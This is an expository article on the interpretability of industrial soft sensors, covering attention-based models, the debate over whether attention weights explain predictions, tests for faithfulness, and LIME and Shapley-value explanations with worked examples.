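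### DMASS and the air preheater

The deep multiple attention soft sensor (DMASS) uses attention both to select the data and to build the model. Guo, Liu and colleagues described it in *A self-interpretable soft sensor based on deep learning and multiple attention mechanism* (online 2022, in print 2023) and tested it on the rotor of an air preheater.

A rotary air preheater is a large, slowly turning drum of metal plates in a power station. Hot flue gas heats the plates, which then warm the air on its way to the furnace. One end of the drum is much hotter than the other and expands more, so the drum bends and air leaks through the gaps at its edge. Operators can move the seals to close the gaps if they know how far the drum has bent. Lian, Liu and colleagues (2020), two of whom also worked on DMASS, used a soft sensor to estimate the bending because few hardware sensors were available. For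 their earlier model, they selected the inputs before training with grey relational analysis, a statistical measure of how similarly two curves move.

DMASS makes this choice with attention weights. Variable attention assigns a weight to each candidate input, and time-lag attention assigns one to each of its past readings. An engineer can look at the weights and ask why a particular thermometer or delay received so little weight, which isn't possible with Dow's equations.

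The modelling part contains what Guo, Liu and colleagues call a self-attention activation structure, which provides an expression for the features that the network extracts. Attention can provide one because its output is a weighted sum, which is an ordinary formula once the weights are known, such as 0.67v₁ + 0.24v₂ + 0.09v₃. But a standard attention layer computes new weights for each sample, so engineers can't check the formula once and rely on it from then on, as they can with the column equation.

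DMASS also predicts an interval, which is useful for setting a moving seal. If the estimate is 19 mm, an operator would set the seal more cautiously with an interval of 15 to 23 mm than with one of 18 to 20 mm.

To check the explanations, Guo, Liu and colleagues compared them with the known mechanism of the deformation. The physics is simple enough to show what such a check involves. A disc of radius R and thickness H, whose two faces differ in temperature by ΔT, bends at its edge by roughly

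αΔT R²/(2H)

where α is the expansion of the metal per degree. For a steel rotor with a radius of 5 metres, a thickness of 2 metres and a difference of 250 °C, this gives about 19 mm. The temperatures at the two ends should therefore have large weights, and the weights over time should reflect how long the metal takes to warm up.

Agreement with the mechanism is reassuring, but it is a weak test. Most preheater temperatures follow the boiler's load, so the model could put its weight on the wrong one, as with the column's two thermometers. Developers who know the answer may also keep adjusting a model until its weights look right. A plausible explanation also doesn't protect the estimate itself. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Soft Sensors* that deliberate input changes too small to see can make deep soft sensors give false estimates.

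### Recurrent networks

Many attention-based soft sensors add attention weights to a recurrent network, which reads the measurements in time order and carries a running summary from each step to the next. The two common types are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU). In 2021, Xiaofeng Yuan and colleagues published an LSTM for hydrocracking with spatiotemporal attention (attention over both variables and time). In *Dual Attention-Based Encoder-Decoder*, Feng, Zhao and Sun (2021) used one LSTM to read the inputs and another to estimate several quality variables in sequence, because these variables depend on one another. They tested the model on data from a cigarette factory and a multiphase flow rig.

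This kind of network usually applies the weight for 11:40 to the running summary at that time, which also contains information from 11:35, 11:30 and earlier. A large weight on 11:40 may therefore reflect an event at 11:20 if the summary still contains information about it. Weights on the variables are easier to interpret if the network applies them to the raw readings before the LSTM.

Newer designs deal with more of the defects in plant data. Wang, Sui and Xiong (2025), in *面向多采样率数据的TTPA-LSTM软测量建模*, combine measurements sampled at fast and slow rates. They reduce the weight of the fast ones with a decay function of their own design, so training alone doesn't determine the weights. They tested the sensor on a penicillin fermentation and a debutaniser, a column that removes butane. *Resolving Steam Turbine Casing Thermal Management Challenges* applies two stages of attention and a GRU to the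 temperature of a turbine's casing. Engineers previously used physical models for such temperatures, but these needed accurate parameters and a lot of computing, which made them hard to run in real time on small embedded processors.

He, Li and colleagues, in *Novel Distributed GRUs Based on Hybrid Self-Attention Mechanism for Dynamic Soft Sensing*, apply self-attention before the GRUs and devote one attention stage to information related to product quality. They report good results on two industrial datasets but note that nobody has tried the method in actual production. Much of this literature has the same limitation, because it tests models on recorded data. Dow's equations, by contrast, had been in service for a decade and were audited regularly.

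### A transformer for hydrocracking

A transformer uses self-attention to compare all time steps directly. At least in the first layer, each weight therefore refers more clearly to a particular moment than it would in a model that keeps a running summary. *AMCT-Former* is designed for plants whose instruments report at different times. It applies one transformer stage across variables and another over time.

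In *Input-output Driven Cross-Attention for Transformer for Quality Prediction of Light Naphtha*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues built a transformer for a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The target variable was C5, a group of hydrocarbons with five carbon atoms. They trained the model on 80% of 2,580 samples recorded at a Chinese plant from 2016 to 2018. Its RMSE was 0.27, compared with 0.43 for an LSTM, a GRU and an earlier transformer called LogTrans. Its R² was 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the best of the other three.

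The network also receives past values of the target, which explain most of its advantage. In a separate test without them, its RMSE rose to 0.51, worse than the plain LSTM's. Adding a single past value lowered it to 0.31. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the competing models also received past values. If they didn't, the comparison shows mainly that the last known C5 content predicts the next one well, and a plant could use that relationship in a much simpler model.

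Yang and colleagues don't display any attention weights, and the most distinctive ones, from the cross-attention step, would be of limited help. In that step, the queries come from the process data and the keys and values come from past C5 measurements, so the weights would show which past measurements counted, but not which thermometer or flow meter did. An engineer sees only the estimate, so in practice this sensor is a black box, even though it uses as much attention as the others.

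### Checking weights against a known delay

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Delay-Guided Attention for Quality Prediction in Multistage Manufacturing*, used a harder test than agreement with known physics. They shifted parts of the data in time by a known amount and checked whether their model, DAMF, recovered the shift.

DAMF is for plants with several stages in series. The main dataset comes from a liquid sugar plant, where the feed passes through a melter, two parallel saturators and then a third saturator. It contains 22,854 observations at 15-minute intervals, with 24 input variables and the final yield flow as the target. For each pair of neighbouring stages, one network estimates the probability of every delay from 0 to 5 steps (0 to 75 minutes). A second network calculates an ordinary attention score for each delay and adds to it a multiple of the logarithm of that delay's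 probability.

Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so adding the logarithm of a probability to a score multiplies its exponential by that probability. Suppose three delays have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first network gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the multiple of the logarithm is 1, the weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.25, 0.72 and 0.03. The middle delay now has the largest weight, although its original score was lower than the first delay's.

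On the original sugar data, DAMF had an RMSE of 5.24, averaged over three runs, and an R² of 0.67. The best competitor, a neural network called MultistageNet that also follows the order of the stages, had an RMSE of 5.75. LightGBM, which sums the predictions of decision trees, had 5.98. Linear regression had 8.86, and a plain LSTM did worse than always predicting the mean. DAMF's RMSE was about 12% lower than LightGBM's, a modest gain.

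To test delay detection, Zhang and colleagues shifted half of the eligible segments of the sugar data and generated an artificial series with known delays. DAMF raised fewer false alarms than MultistageNet or cross-correlation, the classical method of sliding one series along another until they match. On the artificial series, cross-correlation estimated the size of a delay about as well as DAMF. In tests of the delay network's components, the complete network's estimate was within one step of the true delay 90% of the time, and it correctly classified 76% of delays of four steps or more as large.

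The delay network learns from examples with known delays, which a real plant doesn't have, so Zhang and colleagues had to create them by shifting segments of the data. They treat the unshifted segments as having no delay, although sugar takes time to move between stages in those segments too. The test therefore shows that DAMF can detect an added shift, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would recover the plant's actual transport times.

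The engineer sees a line that shows the estimated delay between two stages over time, for example a jump from 0 to 60 minutes and back. This is easier to use than a table of weights, because someone who knows the flow rate and the vessel volumes can check it. The raw estimates fluctuate, so a smoothing algorithm that penalises sudden changes draws the line, but the forecast uses the unsmoothed probabilities. An engineer who asks why a forecast was wrong therefore sees a smoothed version of one part of the calculation.

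Adding prior information to the scores also affects what one can conclude from the weights. *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework* describes a fault-diagnosis model that favours sensors central to the process and penalises unstable ones. It gives users a heatmap and a ranking of the top sensors. The ranking is consistent from sample to sample, but some of that consistency must come from the preferences the developers built in.

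### KANS and the map of sensors

In 2021, Chen and Ge used self-attention and an LSTM to build a graph of process variables, according to *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022). A graph here is a network of points joined by lines, with one point per sensor. Tew, Li and colleagues (2025), in *KANS*, made the graph the main part of the explanation. Their soft sensor works out for itself which sensors belong together, without a plant diagram:

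- Each sensor gets a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts.
- The program compares the embeddings of every pair of sensors and links each sensor to those most similar to it.
- Within these links, it scores each neighbour from its embedding and its last 85 readings, and softmax turns the scores into weights.
- It adds up the neighbours' readings with these weights, and further layers combine the results for all sensors into one estimate.

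Tew and colleagues call the graph learning unsupervised. It needs no known graph, but the embeddings are trained to reduce the error in estimating the target, so the learned graph can change with the target.

The data come from a multiphase flow rig at Cranfield University, where instruments recorded pressures, flows, densities and levels once a second at 20 combinations of air and water flow. The team predicted six of these variables, one at a time, from the others. The test therefore has plentiful target values, unlike a plant with one laboratory sample per shift. The table gives the RMSE as a percentage of each target's range.

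| Target variable | PLS | Best of seven other methods | KANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator pressure | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Air flow | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Water density | 5.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Riser temperature | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Separator level | 6.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Valve position | 7.7 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

The seven methods include PLS and a GRU. The GRU was the best of the seven for every target except valve position, where it was a close second. KANS had a clear advantage for air flow, level and valve position, but hardly any for pressure and density.

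Some of the other published figures don't fit these errors. For the separator pressure, KANS has an R² of 0.95 and the GRU 0.90, although their RMSEs are almost the same. If both models had been scored on the same test data, KANS's R² would be about 0.91. They may have been scored on slightly different samples, in which case the small differences in the table mean little.

An engineer gets three heatmaps for each target: the correlations between the raw readings, the correlations between the embeddings, and the attention weights. Tew and colleagues point out that three flow meters form a cluster in the embeddings and that sensors along the air supply group together in both correlation maps. They take this as evidence that KANS has captured how the process works. But an engineer could have found any cluster visible in the raw correlations without a neural network. Links that appear only in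 the embeddings would be more useful, if someone then confirmed them on the rig.

For the separator pressure, the attention map has high weights for the pressure gauges at the bottom and top of the riser, the vertical pipe. Tew and colleagues conclude that pressure matters for the operation of the separator, and that a higher weight means a larger contribution to the estimate. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because a weight shows how much of one sensor's readings enters another sensor's row, and later layers multiply each row by constants that the attention map doesn't include.

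### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Another approach is to show the engineer physical quantities instead of weights. *Interpretable Spatio-Temporal Features Extraction based Industrial Process Modeling and Monitoring* (Wang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model called STCIM. The model uses self-attention to relate measurements from different parts of a plant, but the part an engineer can interpret is a later, narrow layer. Training forces the numbers in this layer to behave like particular physical quantities, whereas nobody could say what the numbers in the narrow layer of the viscosity sensor's autoencoder meant.

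The main test was a 330-megawatt coal-fired power station. The target is the electrical output N, in megawatts. The latent variables are the fuel actually burning, r, in kilograms per second, and the steam pressure, p, in megapascals, each at the current time step and the one before. Neither is an input to the model. Three equations from an existing physical model connect them, and two of these are:

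- 3266 dp/dt = 6.77r − E
- 12 dN/dt = E − N

E, the power that the steam delivers to the turbine, depends on the pressure and the opening of the turbine valve. The first equation is an energy balance in which the pressure rises if the fuel supplies more energy than the turbine takes. Training penalizes STCIM for errors in predicting the target, and adds further penalties when its latent variables violate the equations. Without the further penalties, it would be an ordinary data-driven network.

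An engineer can also use the equations to check an estimate. In steady operation nothing changes, so N = E = 6.77r, and each kilogram of coal per second yields 6.77 megawatts. If the model shows 40 kilograms per second during steady running, the output should be about 271 megawatts, and an estimate of 300 would be suspicious. An engineer can't do this calculation with attention weights of 0.67 and 0.24, because they have no units and no physical law relates them.

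Wang and colleagues trained the model under one operating condition and tested it under that condition and a new one. They compared it with two neural networks that include physical equations and two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns. The table gives the mean absolute error of STCIM and the best competitor for each quantity.

| Quantity | STCIM, same condition | Best competitor | STCIM, new condition | Best competitor |
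|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Fuel | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Steam pressure | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

According to the text, STCIM had smaller errors than every competitor in the new condition, but the table shows two ties. STCIM's strength is that it did well on all three quantities. The network that matched it on power had more than twice its error on the fuel, and the one that came closest on the fuel had a pressure error of 1.38.

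The plant has records of the fuel and the pressure, so Wang and colleagues could compare the latent variables with measurements, a more direct check than judging whether a heatmap looks reasonable. When they removed the penalties for violating the equations, the latent variables no longer matched the plant's records, so their physical meaning comes from the equations, not the attention. The attention layer improved accuracy. Replacing it with a convolutional network raised the error in power in the new condition from 0.46 to 1.08.

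This approach needs equations that someone already trusts, which Wang and colleagues name as its main limitation. They add that more complicated equations can stall the training. Equations can also go out of date. The figure of 6.77 depends on the coal. If a wetter delivery yields only 6.0 megawatts per kilogram per second, an output of 270 megawatts needs 45 kilograms per second. A model that still relies on 6.77 would tend towards 40, which is 11% too low even though its name and units are right.

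## Do attention weights show what drove a prediction?

A large attention weight doesn't always mean a large effect on the prediction. Suppose the tray temperature has a weight of 0.67 and a value of 0.1, and the reflux has a weight of 0.24 and a value of 2. The tray temperature adds 0.67 × 0.1 = 0.067 to the weighted sum, while the reflux adds 0.24 × 2 = 0.48. An engineer who looked only at the weights would attribute an unusual estimate to the tray temperature, although the reflux contributed about seven times as much.

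Multiplying each weight by its value solves this particular problem. In real networks each value is a list of numbers, and *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a similar correction that uses the magnitude of the list. A magnitude is never negative, so the engineer still can't tell whether an input raised or lowered the estimate.

Different weights can also produce exactly the same prediction. Suppose two thermometers on the tray, T1 and T2, both have a value of 0.9. With weights of 0.60 and 0.07, they add 0.603 to the sum, and they add the same amount if the weights are swapped. The first set of weights suggests that T1 mattered more and the second suggests that T2 did, but the estimate gives no reason to prefer either set.

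Different attention weights can give the same result even without duplicate instruments. In the earlier column example, the tray temperature, reflux and pressure had values of 0.9, −0.4 and 0. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a weighted sum of 0.507, and so do weights of 0.57, 0.015 and 0.415. In the second set, the pressure has a large weight but contributes nothing to the sum because its value is 0.

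Alternative weights that give the same output are more common with more inputs and rarer with longer lists of values. With 100 past readings and lists of 64 numbers, a new set of weights has to meet 65 conditions, because 64 sums must stay the same and the weights must add up to 1. That leaves at least 35 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. However, a trained network might never produce these alternatives. Whether that matters was one of the main points in a 2019 dispute among language researchers.

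### The dispute over text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks on language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Most of the networks read the text in both directions with an LSTM and then applied attention to the words. Jain and Wallace argued that if the attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

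They compared the weights with the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as an input changes, and with the change in the output after deleting a word. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. A τ of 0.4 means that the two rankings put only 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step, τ was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84.

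Next, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, which often barely changed the output. Shuffling did change the output a lot for hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was the same.

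Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights rank the importance of whatever reaches the attention layer, which earlier layers may already have mixed. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the network put the text in a different category. Removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in a recurrent network with attention over sentences, at least 85% of the texts in each dataset stayed in the same category.

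Serrano and Smith then removed weights one after another until the predicted category changed. In every network with a recurrent or convolutional layer before the attention, removing weights in order of gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of size. In networks without such a layer, ordering by size worked about as well as ordering by gradient, or better. This fits the pattern Jain and Wallace found, and suggests that much of the difficulty of explaining predictions by attention weights comes from mixing the inputs before weighting them.

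Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the alternative attention weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text without showing that any one trained network would produce them. So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network to match the first one's outputs with attention weights as different as possible.

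It succeeded. On film reviews, the second network had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, even though their weights were almost as different as they could be. (F1 combines the share of positive reviews found with the share of "positive" verdicts that were right, and 1 is perfect.) Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested the weights in a simple network that saw each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. The alternative weights also did badly on two of the other three datasets, but on the third they worked as well as the originals.

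Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether the user wants a plausible story or a faithful account of the calculation. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, which is a serious problem for an engineer who needs a faithful account to trace a bad estimate. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes an experiment in which networks learned to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them. A soft sensor could similarly depend on an unreliable analyser while putting almost no weight on it.

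### From words to measurements

These results may not carry over to soft sensors. The last step of a text classifier turns a score into a probability, which hardly moves once it is close to 0 or 1. For example, a score of −4.6 gives a probability of 0.01 and a score of −6 gives 0.0025, so a large change in the score makes only a tiny change in the output. A soft sensor usually has no such step, so changing its attention weights should affect the estimate more visibly. It also tends to have fewer inputs than a film review has words (179 on average in this dataset). On the other hand, neighbouring thermometers repeat one another at least as much as words do, and many soft sensors have the same kind of recurrent layer that caused trouble in the text classifiers.

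An experiment on electricity demand is closer to plant work because its model predicts quantities instead of categories. Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, trained a network to forecast demand in Panama for the next 24 hours. The network summarises the past week, then applies attention to the weather and calendar data for each of the coming hours. A user would naturally assume that the hour with the largest weight drove the forecast peak.

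Over 31 days, the forecast timing of the peak had a median error of zero hours and was exactly right on 16 days. The hour with the largest weight missed the actual peak by a median of five hours and never matched it. The three hours around the actual peak got only 16% more weight than they would have if all hours were weighted equally. But the weights had a similar shape every day and became nearly equal when Akamatsu and Yamanaka replaced the weather data with averages, so they weren't random.

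The experiment refutes the obvious reading of the weights, but it doesn't prove them unfaithful. The network applies them to weather data, and a hot afternoon may help predict an evening peak. Repeating the previous week's peak hour also gave a median error of zero and 16 exact matches, so the network could have learned the timing mostly from past demand.

### Four tests for a soft sensor

The most direct test is to remove the inputs with large weights and see whether the estimate changes. In the column example, where the original estimate was 2.5%, setting the tray temperature's weight to zero and rescaling the other two gives 1.7%. Doing the same with the reflux gives 2.8%. Removing the pressure, which contributed nothing, still gives 2.55% because rescaling enlarges the other weights. A team should therefore ignore very small changes, such as those below the error of the laboratory measurement.

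Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, ran this kind of test on a model that forecasts measurements of hospital patients. Removing the three largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while removing the three smallest changed it by about 0.00001. They take this as evidence that the weights are faithful. The model applies attention directly to each variable's latest value and trend, without first passing them through a recurrent layer, so the result agrees with the 2019 results for networks without recurrent layers, where the weights were more reliable.

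It was a fairly easy test, though, because removing weights that are already close to zero can hardly change anything. The largest weight may also belong to the last measurement of the quantity being forecast, and almost any forecast gets worse without that measurement. In one forecast of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, the previous creatinine value had a weight of 0.84. A harder test compares the weights with other rankings. *NVExplain* (2026), which explains forecasts by other means, includes a random ranking, attention weights and a gradient method among its comparisons.

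Soft sensor teams can use thousands of ordinary plant readings with no matching laboratory measurement to test whether attention weights are faithful, because the test only requires knowing how much the estimate changes, not whether it gets worse.

Changing the readings themselves also tests the layers before the attention. But setting T1 to its average while T2 stays hot gives the network a combination that never occurred in training, so its response may mean little. Shapley values have a similar difficulty. It is safer to change the readings of related instruments together, for example by substituting the whole tray's readings from another day.

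Retraining the network with different random starting values shows whether the explanation is stable. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this eight times per dataset. On one set of reviews the weights stayed much the same, while for patients without diabetes they varied widely. Akamatsu and Yamanaka trained their network three times. The median error of the forecast peak was zero each time, but the median distance between the largest weight and the actual peak was 4.5, 6 and 1 hours. If a soft sensor's weight shifts between T1 and T2 from run to run but the total for the two stays near 0.67, the team should report the total. Stable weights can still be misleading, since a network may give weight to the same irrelevant input every time.

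A team can also force the network to use different weights. The simplest way is to make all the weights equal and retrain. If the RMSE stays the same, attention was unnecessary, and there is little point in showing anyone the weights. For example, equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". *Why Attention Fails* (2025) similarly reports that time-series transformers work without attention that adapts to the input.

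If equal weights do make the model worse, the next step is to train a rival, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. For a soft sensor, the rival could minimise

(ŷ′ − ŷ)² − λD(w′, w)

where ŷ and w are the original estimate and weights, ŷ′ and w′ are the rival's, and D measures how much the weights differ. The team raises λ, which rewards different weights more strongly, until the two estimates disagree by more than the laboratory error. If the weights have moved a long way by then, the original heatmap is only one of many that fit the same predictions.

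The remaining test uses data whose true causes are known. Fault-detection researchers often use the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. *ABIGX* (2023) checks its explanations against the known root causes of 14 faults. For example, when the plant loses one of its feeds, the explanation should point to that feed's flow meter and valve. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same plant to compare two post-hoc methods on an LSTM. The methods mostly picked the same variables, but the one based on Shapley values was sometimes closer to the root cause. A soft sensor team could also use the simulator, with a product composition as the target.

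The cause of a fault can differ from the basis of a prediction. For example, a model may recognise a lost feed from a falling pressure downstream. A large weight on that pressure would then be faithful to the model, even though the pressure isn't the root cause. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that no flat list of scores can faithfully explain a time-series model as a whole. It proposes a standard based on graphs, which can show that one variable acts through another.

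A model may also have failed to learn the true cause. *Why Attention Fails* describes artificial data in which each event depended on the one before it. A transformer called PatchTST didn't focus on the events, but it also hadn't learned the rule connecting them, so its attention weights may have accurately reflected how it made its poor predictions.

Both complications disappear if the team uses a made-up target. It could generate T, R and ten irrelevant inputs independently of one another and calculate y = 2.0 + 0.3T − 0.1R. A model that predicts y almost perfectly must be using T and R, because the other ten inputs carry no information about y. If the model puts most of its attention weight on those ten, the weights are misleading. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the inputs in a real plant are correlated.

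### When the weights look right

Many papers judge attention weights by whether they make sense to an expert. This measures plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa.

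The hospital model shows how easily reading attention weights as explanations can go wrong. Joshi and Hauskrecht examine a patient with a dangerously high level of lactate, which can mean that the body isn't getting enough oxygen. The largest weights were on bicarbonate (0.22), lactate itself (0.17) and breathing rate (0.11). Joshi and Hauskrecht give a sound medical reason for each of the eight variables with the largest weights. Platelets, for example, may reflect poor circulation in the smallest blood vessels.

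But under the model's equations, the weights can't respond to how ill the patient is. The scores depend on which variable the model is forecasting, which variables the hospital has measured and how long ago, but not on the measured values. A patient with normal lactate and the same schedule of tests would get exactly the same weights. The medical reasons may all be correct, and the weights may still describe which variables generally help to forecast lactate. But the weights can't show what was special about this patient, and their agreement with medical knowledge didn't reveal this limitation.

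Engineers can be just as generous in judging heatmaps. Suppose a plant has 22 instruments and an engineer would accept any of eight as a sensible choice for the largest weight. A random heatmap would pass 36% of the time, and more often if the engineer finds reasons to accept other instruments after seeing it. The check is also least useful when it is most needed, which is when a model relies on a misleading input. If a model depends on a flow meter that happened to follow product quality last year, but its heatmap highlights the tray temperature as everyone expected, nobody will look further. A large weight on the flow meter would have been more helpful, although the engineers might have rejected the model because of it.

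Expert judgement would be more useful if the engineers wrote down their expectations before seeing the heatmap, including which inputs should have almost no weight. The developers could also mix real heatmaps with shuffled ones. If the engineers can't pick out the real ones, their approval can't be used to judge the model.

### What soft sensor studies have tested

Tew and colleagues read the attention weights in KANS, the soft sensor that builds a map of the instruments, as contributions to the prediction, but they do not test that reading. They do not remove inputs, compare training runs from different random starts or use data with known drivers. For the separator pressure, they report consistent attention across pressure, level, flow, density and temperature. Those are five of the seven kinds of measurement on the rig, so probably no heatmap would have counted against the model.

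*Attention-mechanism based DiPLS-LSTM* (2023) reports that a model for a 660-megawatt coal-fired boiler improves on a plain LSTM in both prediction and interpretability. A plain LSTM has no attention weights, so the model may be counted as more interpretable simply because it has them. Attention weights are also treated as evidence of interpretability outside soft sensors. *TSRM* (2025), a paper on general forecasting, highlights the parts of a series whose normalised weight exceeds 0.85 and presents them as insight into the model's decisions. *SCCAM* (2023) shows attention maps for two faults of the Tennessee Eastman process.

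Of the industrial models described earlier, the sugar plant model came closest to a real test, although its developers checked the delay estimates and not the final attention weights. Comparing DMASS with the physics of the air preheater still only checks it against prior belief. The power station model lost accuracy without its attention layer, which shows that it needed the layer but not that the attention weights explain its estimates.

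Developers can explain an attention model's predictions without using its attention weights. *Interpretable Industrial Soft Sensor Design Based on Informer and Shap* describes a soft sensor built on Informer, a transformer for long sequences. The sensor's developers explained its predictions with Shapley values instead.

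## Can a black box be explained after it is trained?

Most post-hoc methods vary the inputs of a trained model and record how its estimate changes. They need no access to the model's internals, so the same method can explain a neural network, a random forest or an equation. The two best known are LIME, which fits a simple model near one prediction, and Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs.

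### A straight line near one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain the estimate for today's readings x, LIME makes many altered copies z of those readings and runs the black box f on each. It then fits a simple model g to the results, usually a linear one with few inputs, by minimising

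Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The term Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and x, makes nearby copies count more. The user chooses the width σ.

The width σ of LIME's weighting kernel can change the explanation. Suppose a network's estimate of the column's impurity, in percent, is 2.0 + 0.3T up to a temperature of T = 3 and stays at 2.9 above that. At T = 2, the estimate is 2.6%. If LIME samples temperatures of −2, 1, 2, 3 and 6, the network returns 1.4, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9 and 2.9. With σ = 1, the fitted line has a slope of 0.30 points per degree. With σ = 10, the slope is 0.20, because the point at T = 6, on the flat part, now has more weight. Both lines are correct fits, so an engineer needs to know the width as well as the slope.

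Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no straight line will be faithful if the model curves sharply even close to x. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. Speed is rarely an obstacle, as they explained a random forest of 1,000 trees using 5,000 altered copies in under three seconds on a laptop.

### Dividing the estimate among the inputs

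Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payout among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, the most widely used version for explaining models. The inputs take the place of the players, and the payout is the difference between the estimate and a baseline. For input j, the formula is

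φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The quantity v(S) is the estimate one would expect from knowing only the readings in S. In effect, the formula reveals the readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the expected estimate when reading j appears. With two inputs there are only two orders:

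φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)]

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) points out that Shapley values explain how a prediction differs from the average over all cases, while LIME explains how it differs from predictions for similar cases. Shapley values add up exactly to the difference they explain, but LIME's contributions need not.

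Calculating Shapley values exactly becomes impractical beyond about ten inputs. With 30 instruments, there are over a billion sets of inputs to evaluate. Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates only a sample of the sets and estimates the values by weighted least squares.

### Two thermometers, two answers

To calculate v(S), the program has to replace the readings that are not in S with other values. The two common ways to do this can give different explanations of the same estimate.

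The column's two thermometers, T1 and T2, have always given the same reading, and the soft sensor uses only the first: y = 2.0 + 0.3T1 − 0.1R, where T1 and the reflux R are deviations from normal operation. Today T1 = T2 = 2 and R = 0, so the estimate is 2.6%. The baseline estimate, with all deviations at zero, is 2.0%, which leaves 0.6 percentage points to divide among the inputs. If the reflux varies independently of the temperatures, its share is zero, because it is at its normal value today.

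| Known readings | Expected estimate, inputs varied independently | Expected estimate, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| T1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| T2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The columns differ only in the row for T2. If the program varies the inputs independently, knowing T2 reveals nothing about T1, so the expected estimate stays at the baseline. If it respects the correlation, a T2 of 2 means that T1 must also be 2. The formula then gives:

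- varied independently: T1 gets ½(0.6) + ½(0.6) = 0.6, and T2 gets 0
- correlation respected: T1 gets ½(0.6) + ½(0) = 0.3, and T2 also gets 0.3

The values of 0.6 for T1 and 0 for T2 show how the model uses its inputs. Entering a different number for T2 would not change the estimate, so a technician investigating a bad estimate can ignore that thermometer. The two values of 0.3 show which readings carry the information behind the high estimate. Either thermometer alone would be enough to predict it, so T2 could replace T1 if T1 failed.

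For checking a model, the independent version is more useful. Here are the Shapley values of T1 and T2 for the three soft sensors that fit the historical data equally well:

| Temperature terms | Varied independently | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3T1 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| 0.15T1 + 0.15T2 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| 1.3T1 − 1.0T2 | 2.6 and −2.0 | 0.3 and 0.3 |

One of the three is physically absurd. The independent version reveals this immediately, but the version that accounts for the correlation gives the same sensible explanation for all three.

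Explanations that respect the correlation are also confusing when an instrument drifts. If T2 reads 2 degrees high while T1 is normal, the first soft sensor still gives 2.0%, but such an explanation assigns contributions of 0.3 to T2 and −0.3 to T1. These contributions show that the two readings are inconsistent, but they don't correspond to anything the soft sensor calculated.

Like tests that change one thermometer at a time, the independent version runs the model on combinations of readings that never occur, such as T1 = 2 with T2 = 0. This doesn't matter for a linear equation, but it may make a neural network's Shapley values partly arbitrary. A LIME slope may also be partly arbitrary if LIME alters the two readings separately.

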